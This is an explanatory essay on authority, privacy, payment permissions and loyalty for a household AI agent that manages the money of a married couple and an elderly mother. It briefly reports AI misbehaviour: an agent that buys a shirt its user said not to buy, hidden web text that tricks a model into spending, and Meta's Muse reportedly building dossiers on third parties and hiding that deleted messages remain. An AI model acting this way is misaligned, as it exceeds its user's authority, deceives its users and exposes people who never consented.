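The first-instruction rule avoids the problem with OpenAI's 2025 rule, under which a later message could override an earlier one. But it encourages members to rush to give their instructions first. Daniel could set up the agent on a Sunday evening and give it 30 standing instructions before Priya has logged in. He could also tell it to put any future bonus towards the roof, years before there is one to discuss.

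Following the most cautious instruction may not settle a disagreement, because people can disagree about what is cautious. Priya could argue that paying off debt at 22% interest is the prudent choice. Daniel could reply that a leaking roof might damage the house, or that they should keep the $12,000 in savings for emergencies. If the agent treats not spending as cautious, a controlling partner can block every purchase simply by objecting. Daniel might also describe moving the money to an account in his own name as a precaution.

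Waiting for both spouses to agree gives each an equal veto, but delay may hurt one more than the other. If the credit cards are in Priya's name, she legally owes the $220 of monthly interest. Daniel can wait while her fallback, in Nash bargaining terms, gets worse, and then offer her a smaller share. Either spouse could also refuse to approve the mortgage payment until the other gives in on the roof.

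Waiting is the best default when spouses disagree about new, optional spending. The agent should still pay bills that both have already accepted and allow small emergency repairs. It should tell both spouses which spending it has put on hold and what each week of delay will cost. It should also ask them to choose a tie-breaker for this dispute. They may agree to toss a coin or let a friend decide even when they can't agree on the spending itself, because neither knows in advance who will win.

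Daniel and Priya could agree in advance to split money equally when they can't agree on how to use it. If they hadn't agreed on the $12,000 by a set date, Daniel could direct $6,000 to the roof and Priya could direct $6,000 to the cards. Because each would control the same amount without an agreement, Daniel's higher salary or greater patience would give him less of an advantage. Both would also know that stalling couldn't get them more than half.

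This works only if neither of them can get around it. As long as the bank lets either of them withdraw the whole $12,000, Daniel may fall back on logging in and taking it. If the bank offers an account that requires both signatures, the couple could keep large savings there and keep only the money for bills and everyday spending in an account either of them can use.

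## Separate logins, private information and payment permissions

A rule that Daniel and Priya must both approve large payments doesn't protect Priya if Daniel knows the PIN to her phone. He can request the payment on his phone and approve it on hers. To apply any rule about authority, the agent's software has to check who is speaking, what that person may see and what they may spend.

### When a family shares one login

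Suppose Ruth and Daniel use the same login. The agent receives a request to send Maya $20,000 and, ten minutes later, a request to cancel the gift. It cannot tell whether Ruth changed her mind or Daniel overruled her.

A shared login also makes the agent's record of what Ruth wants unreliable. If Daniel types that the gardener isn't worth $200 a month, the agent may save this as Ruth's opinion, and an attorney might later treat it as evidence of her wishes. And the family can't remove one person's access without changing the password for everyone.

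In 2016 a US federal court found that Amazon had unlawfully billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps. The parent's account was open on the device, so Amazon treated a child's tap as the parent's order. Customers could later claim refunds on more than $70 million of charges.

Voice devices make the problem worse because anyone in the room can speak to them. In 2017 a six-year-old in Dallas ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Amazon Echo. When a San Diego television presenter repeated her words on air, viewers reported that their devices had tried to order dollhouses.

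Some devices can recognise individual voices, but relatives often sound alike. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin imitated him well enough to pass HSBC's telephone voice check on the eighth attempt. The twin could see the account balance but couldn't withdraw money. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, and relatives usually have plenty of recordings of each other. A spoken PIN isn't much better, since anyone nearby can hear it.

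### What separate logins can show

Each member of Ruth's family should have their own login, preferably a passkey, which is a secret key stored on their device that they unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Separate logins let the agent attach the right name to each message, keep conversations apart and remove one person's access without affecting the others.

Daniel needs an extra step because he has two roles. When he gives an instruction about Ruth's account, the agent could ask him to choose between "for myself" and "for Mum". The agent would then know which rules to apply, although his answer wouldn't prove where the money was going. The agent would also have a record of his answer in case he later changed his story.

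A login shows whose account is being used, but the person using it may be someone else. In *Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships* (2020), Karen Levy and Bruce Schneier point out that security systems often assume the attacker is a stranger. A partner or relative may know the answers to security questions, own the device or be able to pick it up while the person who uses it is asleep. If Daniel set up Ruth's phone, his fingerprint may unlock it and her password-reset emails may go to him.

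The agent should guard changes to a login more carefully than ordinary payments. If someone tries to add a device to Ruth's account or change her recovery address, the agent could wait several days before accepting the change and tell Ruth through the old address and by phone. Otherwise Daniel could take over her login and pass every check the next day.

Strict checks can also shut Ruth out. Face scans and six-digit codes are hard for some people with poor eyesight, shaky hands or memory problems, and the usual solution is to let a relative complete the check. Ruth should be able to confirm a payment by phone or with a small physical key instead. The agent doesn't need the same proof of identity for every request. It can tell anyone in the house when the plumber is coming, but it should confirm that it is dealing with Ruth before it pays someone new.

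The bank may not know about any of this. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that an agent using its user's credentials looks like the user to everyone it deals with. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse will be able to use logins that people already keep in 1Password, a password manager. If Daniel's Muse used Ruth's banking password, the bank's records would show only that Ruth had logged in.

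Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry their own credentials. A bank could then check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the agent is authorized to do before accepting a request.

### "Don't tell my husband"

Suppose Priya tells the agent that she owes $8,000 on a credit card her husband, Daniel, doesn't know about, and asks it not to tell him. The next day, Daniel asks whether the couple can afford a $12,000 roof, a question the agent can't answer well without taking the debt into account.

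Lawyers who write wills for couples have the same problem, because they must keep each client's information confidential and also tell each client what is relevant. In *A. v. B.*, a New Jersey case from 1999, a law firm prepared wills in which a husband and wife left their property to each other. The firm also took on another woman's paternity claim against the husband. A misspelled name had kept it from noticing the conflict.

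The wife didn't know about the child. If she died first, her property could pass to her husband and eventually to the child, so the firm wanted to tell her. The husband went to court to stop the firm. New Jersey's supreme court allowed it to reveal that the child existed, but not who the child was. The state's rules let lawyers disclose a client's secret to correct a fraud the client had used their services to commit, and the court treated the husband's silence as a fraud on his wife.

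Florida's bar reached a different result in Ethics Opinion 95-4, issued in 1997. A husband told the couple's lawyer that he had secretly changed his will to benefit a woman with whom he was having an affair. The opinion says the lawyer may not tell the wife and must stop representing both spouses.

The two cases differ in their facts and rules as well as their outcomes. The Florida husband confided in the lawyer, while the New Jersey firm learned about the child through another case, and New Jersey's rules on revealing fraud were unusually permissive. But Florida's answer also leaves the wife worse informed, because she learns only that her lawyer has withdrawn over a conflict.

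The American College of Trust and Estate Counsel (ACTEC), an association of lawyers who plan estates, gives more flexible advice in its commentaries on professional ethics. A lawyer who hears a secret should first consider how much it matters. The lawyer can then ignore it if it is trivial or irrelevant, encourage the client to share it if it is important, or withdraw if the clients' interests seriously conflict. ACTEC suggests that a past affair may not need disclosure, but it takes a different view of a husband who says he will leave his wife as soon as she has signed a trust agreement.

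This distinction works well for household agents. If Priya is hiding a birthday present, the agent can keep quiet. Her $8,000 debt affects a decision she and Daniel are making together, so the agent should encourage her to tell him. If she refuses, it shouldn't assure him that they can afford the roof.

However, if the agent suddenly refused to discuss the roof, Daniel would realize that something was wrong. The agent could avoid this by answering every such question with what the shared account can cover and a warning that it never factors in either spouse's private information. Daniel would learn nothing about Priya from a warning he gets every time, and the warning is true, so the agent doesn't have to lie.

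### Agreeing in advance what to share

The couple in *A. v. B.* had signed a letter saying that one spouse's information might become available to the other, but the letter didn't clearly require the firm to share everything. The court advised lawyers to settle this explicitly before they start work. ACTEC says that, without an agreement, lawyers should presume that joint clients share all relevant information. If both spouses consent, some lawyers instead represent them separately and keep each one's secrets.

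| | Share everything relevant | Keep separate confidences |
|---|---|---|
| What Daniel learns about Priya's debt | The agent tells him, and Priya knows in advance that it will | Nothing, unless Priya tells him |
| Main benefit | Both spouses decide with the same facts | Each can ask for advice without the other finding out |
| Main danger | It can expose someone who is preparing to leave an abusive partner | The agent may help one spouse make a decision they would regret if they knew more |

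Full sharing suits a lawyer preparing two wills because the work is limited and the clients can speak to someone else about private matters. A household agent, however, might hear about Priya's health, her friends and her doubts about the marriage. If she is saving money to escape from Daniel, telling him could put her in danger.

The better default is to share information about shared accounts and keep everything else private. Daniel can already see every payment from the joint account on the bank's website, so the agent shouldn't help Priya hide one. But it shouldn't tell him about her own credit card or her questions about divorce. If the couple want to share more, each should agree from their own login, and either should be able to stop sharing at any time.

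The agent should refuse to help deceive Daniel, but it shouldn't decide for itself when to reveal Priya's secrets. It can't take back a disclosure, and it may have only Priya's side of the story, whereas the law firm in the New Jersey case had documents and professional judgement. New Jersey's approach might still seem fairer, since Daniel could spend $12,000 on a roof without knowing about the debt.

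Daniel's request not to tell his mother, Ruth, about something is different when it concerns her own money. If he moves $5,000 out of her savings, the transaction isn't private to him, so the agent should keep showing her every payment from her account, even if he asks it not to.

Nobody should promise Priya complete secrecy, though, because a court can order spouses to hand over relevant records in a divorce, which could include conversations with an agent.

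### Partners who use shared technology to watch each other

Most surveillance by partners doesn't require hacking. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed et al., 2018) studied the experiences of 89 people, including survivors of partner violence and professionals who helped them. The abusers often used an account's ordinary screens and menus, which they could access because they owned the account, shared it or had forced the victim to reveal the password. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee et al., 2018) found that many apps people can use to spy on partners have legitimate purposes, such as finding a lost phone or tracking a child.

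An agent can make such surveillance easier by doing the reading. A year of card payments shows Priya's lunches, train fares and appointments. Daniel would once have needed hours to work out her routine from them, but now he could ask the agent for a summary. If the agent also reads their messages, it could tell him whom she sees and what she says about him.

Muse has attracted criticism for collecting this kind of information. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed internal instructions for Muse to update files every hour on its users and the people they mention. The files cover relationships, disputes, and "tensions and alliances", and include people who don't use Muse. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) describes similar findings by WIRED, including an instruction to keep a page for every person in the user's life.

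*Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, from the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also criticises the product. Nobody seems to have filed a formal complaint with a regulator.

Meta didn't dispute TIME's findings. It says that Muse remembers what users choose to share so that it can be helpful, that no other user's agent can access those files, and that it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. But keeping users' files separate doesn't protect Priya from Daniel, who can open Muse's files through a file browser and so could probably read its notes about her. She can't inspect or correct them unless he lets her.

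Asking Muse to forget something may not solve this either. According to TIME, the original message can remain in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this. If Priya confided in Muse on Daniel's account and then asked it to forget, he might still find her message.

Some monitoring is useful. Ruth may want Daniel to get an alert about any payment above $500 to someone new, because it could be a scam. She can allow that without letting him see what she spends on lunch. In general, the agent should tell people when somebody has set an alert on their spending, and it should give spouses totals for groceries or travel rather than a timeline of each other's day. An abusive partner could still go through the bank statement line by line, but he would have to do it without the agent's help.

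### Passwords, tokens and signed mandates

If Ruth gives the agent her banking password, it can do anything she can do on the bank's website. An access token, a piece of data that an app presents in place of a password, is safer because it can limit the app to certain actions, such as reading transactions. Ruth can also cancel one app's token without changing her password.

Tokens usually describe what an app may do in general, not its current task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the agent holds a valid token that the user approved weeks earlier. Only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy.

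Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to close this gap with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Its Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and its Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. When the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign for it. When they aren't, the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly like this:

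1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with limits, such as a price range and a list of shops.
2. A trusted screen, which runs ordinary code instead of an AI model, shows the limits to the user. When the user approves, it signs the mandate.
3. The agent chooses a product, and the shop signs a record of the items and price.
4. The agent fills in a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and signs it with its own key.
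5. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase fits the limits before the money moves, then issue receipts.

In one example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it makes a $199 purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every AI model as a potential attacker because hidden text on a web page could trick it. The checks therefore happen outside the model, so even a tricked agent couldn't spend $2,000.

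Ruth could use these limits for some of her bills. If her electricity company accepted AP2, she could authorise up to $300 a month for twelve months, with a total budget of $2,500. The company and the payment firms would reject any payment outside those limits.

But AP2 is mainly for shopping. Its initial version supports payments such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later. Ruth's gift to Maya and Daniel's transfer for the roof don't involve a shop's checkout, so the best-developed protection doesn't cover the payments her family is most likely to fight over.

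### When a permission outlives the decision

Short permissions reduce the risk that somebody changes their mind while a permission is still in force. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished the task. Muse's permissions can also cover only a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But very short permissions bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them, a problem Meta's executives also raised with Axios.

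A household needs both standing permissions, such as twelve months of electricity payments, and one-time permissions, such as paying for a roof. Before using a standing permission, the agent should check for a more recent instruction. If Ruth says in June that she is moving house, the agent shouldn't pay the old electricity company in July just because the permission covers six more payments.

Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that every company involved can check. For the shirt, the signed record would prohibit any purchase, so the shop would reject the order even if the agent had a valid token. A reference number would link the records of the agent's provider, the shop and the payment company.

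This would help settle many disputes about what the agent did, but not about whether the user's spouse had agreed.

### Two owners, an attorney and a revoked power

AP2's eight built-in payment limits cover the payee, the amount, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, the date, the card or other payment method, the company that initiates the payment, and the purchase the payment belongs to. None of them requires a second owner's approval, identifies the signer as somebody's attorney, or checks whether the signer still has authority.

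Developers can add new limits to AP2 if they specify the required data and how to check it. For example, a limit could require signatures from both Daniel and Priya for any purchase above $500. But the shops or payment companies would have to support the new limit, and a couple can't make them. Until then, the agent can collect both approvals itself before it signs a purchase.

A revoked power of attorney is harder to handle. Suppose Daniel, as Ruth's attorney, signs a twelve-month mandate in January and Ruth revokes his power in March. Each later payment could still match the payee, amount and date in the mandate. AP2's documentation says agents should give users a way to manage active mandates, so Ruth may be able to cancel this one. But she would have to know it existed, and Daniel may have created it under his own login.

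*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent's authority at each transaction. It looks up the agent's powers in the same record that governs an organisation's human delegates and checks that the information is current. It then sets the amount aside from an overall limit so that two payments can't use the same allowance. A family version could record that Daniel holds Ruth's power of attorney and reject his next payment after she revoked it.

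*Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (2026), a proposed internet standard, lets services check online whether a permission is still valid. If Ruth cancelled one agent's permission, the protocol's "cascade revocation" would also withdraw any permissions that agent had passed on to other agents.

A scheme called VERA, described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), treats permissions as a network of links. When somebody withdraws one link, people keep access to a shared agent as long as another independent path remains. Daniel has two paths to Ruth's account:

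- Ruth → power of attorney → Daniel → agent
- joint ownership → Daniel → agent

If Ruth revokes the power of attorney, only the first path disappears. This matches the law, but Ruth may think she has stopped Daniel, so the agent should tell her that the second path remains. The rule works better for an account that either owner can use alone than for one that needs both signatures, where a single valid path shouldn't be enough.

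None of these designs can establish the facts it relies on, such as whether a power of attorney is genuine. That is easier to check in England and Wales than in the United States, because people appointed under many registered lasting powers of attorney can give a bank a code to view an online summary of the document.

### Who loses the money when something goes wrong

Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals Ruth's card and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she can lose at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she may have to bear the full cost of any made after those 60 days.

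A transfer counts as unauthorised only if another person makes it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. However, if Ruth gives someone her card or code, their transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that that person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this exception even when a family member goes beyond what the customer allowed.

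Suppose $3,000 leaves an account in Ruth's name alone:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|
| A scammer tricked Ruth into revealing her password, then made the transfer | The bank, apart from her limited share |
| A robber forced Ruth to withdraw cash from a machine | The bank, apart from her limited share |
| Ruth gave Daniel her password to pay bills, and he paid himself | Ruth, until she tells the bank he no longer has permission |
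| Ruth gave an AI agent her password, and it paid the wrong person | Unsettled, but probably Ruth |
| A hacker stole Ruth's password from the agent's provider | Probably the bank, apart from her limited share |

The bank's position doesn't settle what Daniel or the agent's provider owes Ruth. The joint account would be worse for her. Daniel can make transfers from it as an owner, so those transfers would almost certainly not count as unauthorised under Regulation E.

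The rule doesn't mention AI agents. A bank could argue that Ruth made the transfer herself using software, or that she gave her password to the company behind the software, and either argument would leave her with the loss. Bank of America's warning that customers are responsible for what happens after they share a password is therefore probably right about the agent's own transfers. If the warning also covers a later theft by someone else, it goes too far, because a bank can't use its terms to remove the protection Regulation E provides.

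Removing Daniel from the agent's settings doesn't notify the bank, so whenever Ruth removes someone who may know her password, the agent should prompt her to contact the bank.

In the UK, a bank must usually refund an unauthorised payment, minus up to £35, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with their security details. A bank might claim that giving an AI agent a password was grossly negligent. AP2 wouldn't settle such a dispute in either country. According to Luitel, AP2's records can show what a user approved, but the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss.

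### Whom the agent should be loyal to

An agent's maker and its user may want different things. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that books a more expensive hotel because its maker has a deal with the hotel. They argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, since the user may never see the cheaper options the agent rejected.

They want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and run consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to:

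- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- avoid steering users towards their own products or partners against the users' interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consents to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Existing law probably doesn't do this. Software can't owe legal duties, and courts are unlikely to treat its maker as the user's agent because the user doesn't directly control the company. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think Congress needs to act. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. By Genasci Smith and colleagues' account, an earlier draft would have barred agents from benefiting at the user's expense.

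*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies human agents' duties, including loyalty, care and obedience, to AI agents. On this view, an AI agent would wrong a user if it collected training data for its maker while doing the user's shopping. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* puts more weight on having a trusted organisation run the agent and take responsibility for it.

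These proposals assume that the agent owes loyalty to one user. In a family, a stronger duty to that user could make things worse for everyone else. If Daniel holds the subscription, a perfectly loyal agent might help him monitor Priya or get the best possible deal from his mother. *Delegation Rights* (2026) bases an agent's authority on the account holder's permission. That works for deciding whether a website should admit the agent, but it doesn't protect Priya if the account is Daniel's.

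US law requires someone who acts for both sides of a deal to have consent from both. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law on human agents, the representative must also deal fairly with each side and disclose facts that would reasonably affect either one's judgement, unless that person already knows them or doesn't want to know them. The duty to disclose would be hard to reconcile with an instruction like "don't tell my husband". If Priya were buying Daniel's share of their house and her $8,000 debt affected whether she could pay, the agent couldn't represent both of them and conceal the debt.

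Trust law offers a better model for managing everyday money. A trustee often serves beneficiaries with opposing interests, such as a widow who wants income now and children who will inherit what is left. The trustee must treat them impartially and follow the terms of the trust. Daniel and Priya's agent could likewise follow the rules they agreed on, give both the same information about the shared account, and avoid helping either gain an advantage over the other.

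An agent handling Ruth's money should be loyal to her, because most of it is hers and Daniel is supposed to be acting for her. Treating their interests in her $90,000 as equal would be unfair to her.

An impartial shared agent isn't enough if Daniel and Priya start negotiating a divorce. Each should then have a separate agent, much as they would have separate lawyers. The shared agent could keep paying the mortgage and give them both copies of the joint records. It shouldn't pass Priya's private conversations to Daniel's new agent, even if he has always paid the subscription.

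### A permission table for Ruth's family

The family can put most of this into a table for ordinary code to check before the agent pays anyone. The sums below are examples, and Ruth and the couple would choose their own spending thresholds. If the table doesn't permit something, the agent should ask the owner of the money rather than look for the closest match. The $10,000 for Daniel is his current share of the account, so the agent should reduce it when he takes money out for himself.

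A table of permissions can't show whether Ruth has the capacity to make a particular decision or whether someone is pressuring her, so the agent may have a reason to wait even when the table permits a payment.

| Person and role | How the agent checks | What they may see | What they may do alone | What needs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, owner of $90,000 | Her own passkey, physical key or a phone call | Everything about her account, and her own conversations | Spend her money, cancel the power of attorney and change who may see her information | Gifts above $5,000 wait two days and trigger a routine private call |
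| Daniel, joint owner with Ruth | His own passkey; he selects "for myself" | The joint account's balance and payments, but not Ruth's conversations | Spend up to his own $10,000 on himself | Ruth's approval for anything above his share |
| Daniel, Ruth's attorney | His own passkey; he selects "for Mum"; the agent checks that the power is still valid | The financial records he needs to manage her money | Pay her care home and her existing utility bills up to $300 each | Express authority in the document for gifts; no payment that Ruth has refused while she has capacity |
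| Daniel and Priya, owners of their shared account | A separate passkey for each | The shared account and their own private information | Spend up to $500 each | Approval from both above $500 |
| Maya, daughter with no formal role | Her own passkey | Only what Ruth chooses to share | Raise a concern or ask a question | Ruth's permission to see statements |
| Ruth's trusted contact | A phone number Ruth chose | That a payment looks suspicious, but not her balance | Tell the agent what they know | Ruth's express permission to approve or block a payment |
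| Ruth's carer | A prepaid card in the carer's name | The balance on that card | Spend up to $100 a week on Ruth's groceries | Ruth's approval for anything else |
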